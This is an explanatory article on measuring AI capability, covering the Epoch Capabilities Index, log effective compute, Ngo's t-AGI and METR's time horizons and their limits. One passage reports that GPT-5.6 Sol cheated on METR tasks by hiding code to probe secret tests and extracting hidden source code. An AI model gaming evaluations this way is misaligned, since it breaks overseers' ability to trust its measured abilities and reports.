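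Even a perfect fit would not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes no prediction. The researchers set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Stevens allowed exactly this shifting and stretching of numbers on an interval scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions dictate the intervals.

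### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses the same formula with a different fitting procedure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best value. Because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, those two scores have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end is weak evidence of how capable a model is.

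Epoch illustrates the effect of slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but it saturates soon after models reach its level.

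The table lists some of the models that set records when they came out. Epoch AI took the values from the index on 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
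| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The rate of 14 points a year comes from a straight line through the record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for earlier kinds of model was 6 points a year. The order at the top is uncertain because the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) are all well inside Claude Fable 5's interval.

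The formula turns such differences back into scores. If GPT-5 would score 50% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, Claude Fable 5, which is 12.5 points higher on the index, would score about 93%. If the benchmark were as shallow as WeirdML and GPT-5 would still score 50%, Claude Fable 5 would score about 73%. The same gain in ability can therefore look like a breakthrough on one test and modest progress on another. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. It also says that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

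*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On its scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The two models that anchor the ECI are 0.84 units apart on this scale, so 0.55 units is about 13 ECI points. This is close to the later figure of 14, although the periods differ.

### Does the single number hold up?

"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" acknowledges that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, but the simple assumption that it can works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted numbers explained 81% of the variance in scores on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken.

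When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median yearly gain was 0.54 units, almost the same as before. The rate therefore doesn't depend on any single benchmark. It could still depend on the kind of benchmark, because the researchers think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and dropping benchmarks at random keeps that bias.

METR's time horizons provide something closer to an outside check. The researchers fitted a line from capability scores to the logarithm of the horizons, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variance in the held-out models, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. The capability score is probably more than a statistical artefact, since it predicts a separate measurement better than most of the benchmarks it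 combines. However, METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and newer models do better on nearly everything.

Another worry is that companies train for the tests they advertise. The researchers compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the advertised tests, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. This suggests that gaming has not inflated the scores much, but it can't rule out that possibility. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models lag behind.

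The method's estimates also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. It uses each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. The estimates can therefore change even when the models and questions stay the same. This should trouble anyone who thinks the index measures an ability that exists independently of the tests. The researchers would like to use answers to individual questions, but for many benchmarks nobody has published them.

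### Placing people on the scale

An ECI of 162 would be easier to interpret if people had scores as well. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* used published human results to add groups of people to the Rosetta data as if they were models. Average humans, mostly crowd workers, scored 0.55. Skilled generalists, such as doctoral students answering questions outside their own subject, scored 1.54, domain experts 2.54, committees of domain experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81 in the same fit, which used a slightly different set of benchmarks from the original paper's.

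On the Lab's trend line, the best models passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025. The line reaches top performers in October 2027.

The Lab got this sensible order only after removing eight benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande. Most of the eight were built to be easy for people and hard for AI. When the Lab put them back, average humans scored above domain experts. Researchers have mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense puzzles and experts on hard science. The fit estimates difficulty almost entirely from AI models' results, so solving puzzles that the models failed raises people's scores a great deal.

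Missing data explain part of this. When the Lab assumed that experts would score 100% on tests where average humans got nearly perfect scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. But average humans still ranked higher than they should, probably because nobody had tested them on the hardest benchmarks. So the choice of benchmarks can change even the order of the human groups, let alone the distances between them. A single scale works tolerably for language models because they have similar strengths and weaknesses. People have different ones, and the models' abilities are uneven when compared with people's.

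The human data are also thin, with only two to four scores for most groups. The level for top performers rests on two scores of 90%, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on a set of hard competition problems, and the other from the best player of GeoBench. Two published results for experts on GPQA Diamond are 81% and 70%, and one of the other expert scores is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The Lab's 95% interval for the top-performer date, from May 2027 to March 2028, omits the uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale, which may well be the larger problem.

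One commenter objected that AI can't have passed average humans and experts in any ordinary sense, because those people are still employable. The Lab replied that its claim concerns accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks under controlled conditions. That claim is reasonable but much narrower than "passed domain experts" suggests.

### Is ability the logarithm of compute?

Anchoring a scale to WinoGrande or GPT-5 is arbitrary. Some people think it is more natural to measure ability as the logarithm of **effective compute**, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a definition from Epoch researchers, who count an algorithmic improvement as the increase in scale that would have given the same performance without it. For example, if a new method lets a company match an old model with a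 tenth of the computation, the method counts as a tenfold gain.

The direct evidence comes from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. For these, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the formula

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the computation used in training, *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms, and *k* sets how much extra computation helps. Averaged over three families of Meta's LLaMA models, *k* was 0.168. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, which is roughly 9 ECI points. Among the best models, *b* also rose by about 0.3 units a year, so capability would have grown even with computation held fixed. These estimates are shaky, since each family had only four models and *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. But Ruan and colleagues also found that performance rose with the logarithm of computation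 within model families.

A more ambitious version of the argument relies on the shape of benchmark curves. Suppose models go from 10% to 90% on a typical benchmark as effective compute grows tenfold. If the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, they reach 50% when compute has grown by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. On an ordinary axis the same curve is lopsided. Starting from 1 unit of compute, the climb from 10% to 50% takes 2.2 more units, and the climb from 50% to 90% takes another 6.8. A later benchmark that starts at 1,000 units needs a thousand times as much compute for the same climb, but on the logarithmic axis both curves are symmetrical and equally wide. Item response theory uses the same kind of symmetrical curve for human test questions, with ability on the horizontal axis. The argument's conclusion is that the logarithm of effective compute plays the same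 role for AI as ability does for people.

One advocate has tried to convert this into IQ points. If a typical question on an intelligence test goes from 10% to 90% correct over about 50 IQ points, and a typical benchmark does so over one tenfold increase in effective compute, then a tenfold increase adds about 50 IQ points. The advocate calls this a rough guess and puts the plausible range at 25 to 100. At 50 points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases (9 to 36 across the whole range), which makes such systems seem far-fetched in the near future. It isn't clear what an IQ of 1,000 would mean, however, because most IQ tests define 15 points as one standard deviation in the human population, and nobody is 60 standard deviations above the average.

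Critics reply that benchmark curves have this shape by design. Nobody releases a test that models already do well on, so every curve begins low. Scores can't exceed 100%, so every curve flattens at the top. Test makers also mix easy and hard tasks so that a benchmark won't saturate too quickly, which determines how gradually the curve rises. A collection of such curves might look much the same whether AI was improving quickly or slowly.

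The advocate answers that the logarithmic axis still gives the simplest description, with symmetrical curves of similar width. This has some force, because a floor and a ceiling alone don't make a curve symmetrical on one axis and lopsided on another. But the argument depends on the curve's shape between floor and ceiling, and the evidence for that shape is weak. When the Rosetta researchers replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about as good. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variance, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. The widths could also be similar because the people who write benchmarks have similar habits.

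The argument is also partly circular. Effective compute has grown roughly exponentially over the past few years, so its logarithm has risen roughly in line with the date. A curve that is symmetrical against the logarithm will also be symmetrical against the date, so the symmetry alone doesn't show that ability is the logarithm of effective compute. Researchers also infer gains in algorithms from the performance of models, so ability is already part of the definition of effective compute. The LLaMA comparisons avoid both problems because they hold the training method fixed, but they include only twelve models.

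Even with a fixed training method, a different measure of ability gives a different curve. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* starts from test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much compute. Every tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by 12%, so each step on this scale is 12% larger than the one before, while the steps on the logarithmic scale are all equal. The last step would be about 1.6 times the first over five tenfold increases, and about 2.8 times over ten.

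## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

Some researchers measure AI ability by the time a person needs to do the same work. Everyone understands this unit, whereas an ECI point means nothing outside the index, and few people have a feel for a tenfold increase in effective compute.

### Ngo's t-AGI

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a scale based on task length in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He thought treating AGI as a single threshold made less and less sense as systems came closer to it. In his scheme, a system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI beats them at recognising objects in pictures and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI also beats them at exams and most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI at writing a new operating system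 or founding a startup. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for AI because a language model strays further from its training data the longer it works, and because training on long tasks takes more computation and yields less data. In 2023 he judged that the best systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs. He also extended the scale to groups, defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as a system that beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. When he thought about superintelligence, he usually pictured a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

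Each level is still a chosen threshold, because it depends on the word "most", as OpenAI's definition of AGI does. But there is a level for every length of time *t*, so a system's ability could be measured as the longest *t* at which it qualifies. This works only if the time a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, which one commenter doubted. A person might take a month to summarise a 10,000-page book or to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The commenter expected language models to be able to write the summary soon but never to design the lidar. Ngo replied that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, but would master them closer together in time than people would expect without his framework.

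The commenter also pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten can answer in one second some questions about string theory that no AI system of the time could answer. He can do this only because he has studied the subject for years. Ngo thought it was unfair to test AI on questions that an expert had already been working on, and he would count the months of study as part of the task.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

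Nobody can test a system on most cognitive tasks, so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used a narrower measure, METR's time horizon, which they introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tested software and research tasks and dropped the requirement to beat experts. A model only has to succeed half the time at tasks that take people a given length of time.

The study began with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 take people 1 to 30 seconds each. One of these is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take from 1 minute to 30 hours. In one 9-minute task, the model has to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and in an 8-hour one it has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research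 problems with a fixed length of 8 hours. A program scores every task.

To find out how long the HCAST tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. For RE-Bench, success means matching the average score that people reached in about 8 hours.

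Each AI model attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. METR uses the logarithm of *t* as the task's difficulty, rather than inferring difficulty from models' scores as the ECI does. For each model, METR chooses the values of *h* and *α* that best match its successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *α* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

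The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from the same curve (with natural logarithms):

*t*<sub>*p*</sub> = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*α*</sup>

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, so each doubling of a task's length halves the model's odds of success. Its 80% horizon is then a quarter as long, or 15 minutes. It succeeds on 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

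### Human time as a unit

METR's time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so they look like a ratio scale, and METR doesn't need to set two models' scores in advance to define the scale, as Epoch AI does. If METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

That holds only if slower people are slower by the same factor on every task. Kwa and colleagues compared their contractors with METR staff on a few real problems from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff, who maintained the code and knew it well. A missing-file error took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A fault in a statistical procedure took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113. The statistical fault therefore took four times as long as the missing-file error for maintainers,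 but only 1.4 times as long for contractors. The comparison is rough, since the contractor's fix for the statistical fault still needed changes before METR could use it. But it shows that the ratio between two tasks' lengths depends on who does them.

Such differences can also change the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated how long an experienced maintainer would need. Horizons on this set doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The researchers suspect that the annotators underestimated the time needed for the easiest problems, which would make older models' horizons too short and exaggerate later growth.

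Human level has no settled position on the time-horizon scale. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon is the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, and an AGI might stay above that rate on tasks of every length. Yet when they calculated a horizon for their human testers in the same way as for models, it was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people to spend up to 8 hours on a task. They think this figure is too low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up and move on to easier work.

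*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* accounts for these human failures by finding the task length at which Claude and people succeed equally often. The figure is so large because Claude had basically caught up with METR's testers. But if people with better incentives would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

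Even if human times were measured perfectly, each doubling might not make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found such unequal steps and attribute them to the tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for AI systems. A system therefore needs to improve only a little to go from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one, even though that is almost two doublings.

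They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, more closely than the horizons from their own improved model did. They conclude that METR's method may be measuring a general ability score by accident. Like the ECI, such a score can rise in equal steps but can't double. On this reading, the doublings appear only when METR converts equal steps in ability into minutes of human work. Some critics think the exponential mostly reflects how long people take on tasks.

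### The trend since 2019

In the original paper, the horizon is 2 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. At 80% success, the doubling time is 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

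In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and compared doubling times on the two sets.

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so the top row uses those models' old horizons in both columns. The 196-day figure differs from the paper's 207 days because it includes models released later in 2025.

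Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but switching to the new set shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty. No rule determines which tasks belong in the set, so there is no single correct doubling time.

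In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Alexander Barry explained in an analysis for METR (2026) that the procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to shorten those of the weakest, which would make growth look a little too fast. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The table predates the correction, but a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which has little effect on a trend that covers many doublings.

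The data also don't show what kind of curve the growth follows. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by a forum writer, fitted four growth curves to the horizons, including one exponential and one faster than exponential. All four fitted equally well but give quite different forecasts.

### Running out of long tasks

In its report for February 2026, METR (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. The set has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14 in the original, and none longer than 30 hours. METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. With so few tasks, individual ones can strongly affect the result. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only six tasks of 2 to 4 hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise a model's horizon by training it on such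 contests.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry's analysis for METR shows how much this figure depends on choices with no obvious right answer. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. The time humans need for each task is also uncertain. Barry found that most researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, and that allowing for such errors could reduce the horizon by 25% to 40%.

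Barry also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved on its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the fitted curve has to be shallower, so it takes longer to fall to 50%. More tasks above 16 hours would constrain the curve at the long end. With so few of them, a model can get a longer horizon by failing easy tasks, so the measure may not rank models correctly near the top of the range.

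In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In early September this was still the tracker's latest entry, and METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR says it lacks the capacity to test every model and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. The 16-hour limit also affects analysts who use the data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, excludes models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend, so the strongest models are left out.

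OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

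| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting an attempt as a success when the model broke into the scoring system credits it with a task it didn't do, but counting the attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't have done the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids both problems, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

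### Does failure strike at a constant rate?

The 80% horizon matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model, and it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This could happen if a long task is a chain of steps and one failed step ruins the whole. The model's chance of success then shrinks like a radioactive sample with a half-life of *h*:

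P(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 25% of the time on two-hour tasks and 12.5% of the time on three-hour tasks. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* · log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. This prediction is easy to check because it depends only on *h*.

The measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are lower. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. Barry's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, or a ratio of 0.1.

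One reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same half-life on every task, six attempts would all have the same result on fewer than one task in ten. Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% one. So the data are evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but Ord's explanation could still be right about individual tasks, each with its own failure rate.

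The fitting method may also exaggerate the gap. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task under 15 minutes, the ratio rose to more than 0.2. He also reports that other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be about 0.3, close to Ord's prediction. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which uses the same data and allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, concludes that the error runs in the other direction, with METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long.

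The disagreement grows at higher levels of reliability. For a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR's curve, with a slope that matches Opus 4.6's two horizons, gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. He also warned that a few broken tasks could leave every model with a 99% horizon of zero.

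### Other kinds of work

Kwa wrote the note because he thought people were overstating the precision of METR's results and drawing conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. A 4-hour horizon refers to work that takes a person 4 hours, though models usually finish it much faster. People often misread it as meaning that a model can work alone for 4 hours. An employer also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa also doubts that doubling the horizon would double the degree of automation. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

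METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and none of them requires working with other people. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't cover what an experienced employee does in a day. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend holds for more realistic work, though even METR's messier tasks are scored automatically.

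The horizons themselves carry over much less well to other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Those in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. At one doubling every seven months, that is a lag of three to four years. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

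In some areas, task length hardly predicts success. Fithian notes that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa would have expected price to be a decent proxy for hours of work, and he doesn't know why it isn't.

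Ngo expected AI to become able to do tasks of similar length at similar times. This expectation therefore holds fairly well within METR's software tasks, where the time a task takes humans accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates, but much less well across different kinds of work. A model might complete half of the day-long programming tasks it attempts and still fail at a ten-minute task that requires reading a screen, so its level on Ngo's scale would depend on which tasks are counted when deciding whether it can do "most" of them.

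## The view that AI ability can be ranked but not measured

The ECI and METR's time horizons both depend on choices about tasks and curves that the data don't settle. Two essays from 2026 conclude that such numbers can rank AI systems but can't show how far apart they are. Lizka Vaintrob made the case briefly in February in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, warning that she had no real background in benchmarking or statistics. In August, Gregory Lewis developed it at length in *General capability* and applied it to each popular measure, calling the result "a counsel of despair".

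### Why order survives and distance doesn't

Lewis separates two steps between a score and the thing people care about. The first goes from the score to whatever the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and the second goes from that skill to being good at maths. Both steps usually preserve the order of scores. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, as long as the test is fairly reliable and relevant to the subject. But that doesn't mean the first pupil is 50% better. To preserve the distances between scores as well, both steps would have to follow something close to a law.

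A few abilities can be measured directly. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a sprint time is nearly what people mean by speed. Most abilities are more like skill at football. Sprinting helps a footballer and is easy to measure, but Zinedine Zidane's advantage over other professionals wasn't mainly speed, and no scale measures how large that advantage was.

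Vaintrob compares a benchmark to a distorted projection of ability, which exaggerates some gains and understates others. On FrontierMath's 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solutions. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. Someone has to look at the problems to find out, and the conclusion then depends little on the score. She adds that even the ranking can be unreliable. In December 2025, one Gemini model seemed to solve about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while another seemed to solve about 60% and 5%.

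Lewis allows that people can do a little better than ranking. Most would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger than the first. Similarly, he thinks AI ability rises more nearly in line with the ECI than with its 250th power. But showing that progress has sped up requires comparing gaps of similar size, which people judge poorly.

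### Elo ratings

In competitive games the second step almost disappears, because being good at chess is mostly the same thing as beating other players. Elo ratings, which chess federations use, turn the gap between two players' ratings *R* into a chance of winning. Leaving draws aside:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, whether the ratings are 200 and 300 or 2,900 and 3,000. The zero is arbitrary, so a player with twice the rating isn't twice as good. But if each rating is converted to a strength *s* = 10<sup>*R*/400</sup>, the formula becomes

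P(A beats B) = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

Strength is on a ratio scale because it has a true zero, at which a player always loses, and doubling it doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Each doubling is worth about 120 Elo points, so a player who gains 120 points a year improves linearly in rating and exponentially in strength, and both descriptions fit the same games.

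However, this scale measures winning, which depends on the contest as well as the contestants. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and that they apply for the same jobs. An interviewer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's strength on this scale therefore differs enormously between the two cases, though neither she nor Bob has changed. Similarly, the best chess engines never lose to people, which would make them infinitely better by this measure, but they achieve this largely by avoiding the clear mistakes that decide games between humans.

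Researchers can treat any benchmark as a contest between a model and the questions. A model that scores 50% has even odds, and one that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so the first counts as twice as strong. Item response theory does essentially this. It can produce a true ratio scale of success at benchmark questions, but researchers still have to infer the underlying ability from that success.

### How the ECI gets its intervals

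The ECI's link function makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark count for as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. The data don't require this weighting, since a straight line fits them about as well. Data did settle a similar question in chess, where raters replaced a curve based on the normal distribution with the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. For AI benchmarks, results near the top and bottom of the curve are too noisy for a similar test.

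Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a different curve would change individual gaps between models but leave the overall picture much the same. He is more concerned that the method assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. It isn't obvious why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all rise with general ability in the same way. If one assumes only that abler models score higher, the index becomes a ranking.

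The index has also differed from people's impressions. An early version put the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by the later one. Its designers suggested that more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had softened the surprise, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's sense of progress. Either explanation could be right, and the index has no outside standard of distance that could show which.

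### Human time and the two graphs

Vaintrob is more relaxed about time horizons, because they estimate a real quantity. Lewis accepts that minutes are real, but doubts that minutes of human work rise in proportion to ability. He proposes that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty:

*t* = 10<sup>*D* − *H*</sup>

Here *D* is the difficulty of a task and *H* is the ability of the person doing it. If an AI system of ability *C* succeeds half the time when *D* equals *C*, its time horizon is 10<sup>*C* − *H*</sup> minutes. If *C* rises steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially.

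Some evidence supports this. Psychologists often find that completion times are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and in a common model, differences in ability multiply or divide the time a task takes. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has also changed over time much as the logarithm of their horizons has, rising by about 6 percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. We would expect this if METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across doublings of length, since each doubling of the horizon would then bring roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. But some of METR's own data conflict with the proposal. The formula implies that METR's contractors should be slower than its staff by the same factor on every task, and they weren't.

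*WeirdML Time Horizons* explicitly converts scores to time, using language models' predictions of how long a typical human AI researcher would need to reach various scores on WeirdML. The resulting time horizons for AI models rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months. Nobody timed any people, so the result depends on the language models' estimates of how human time grows with the score.

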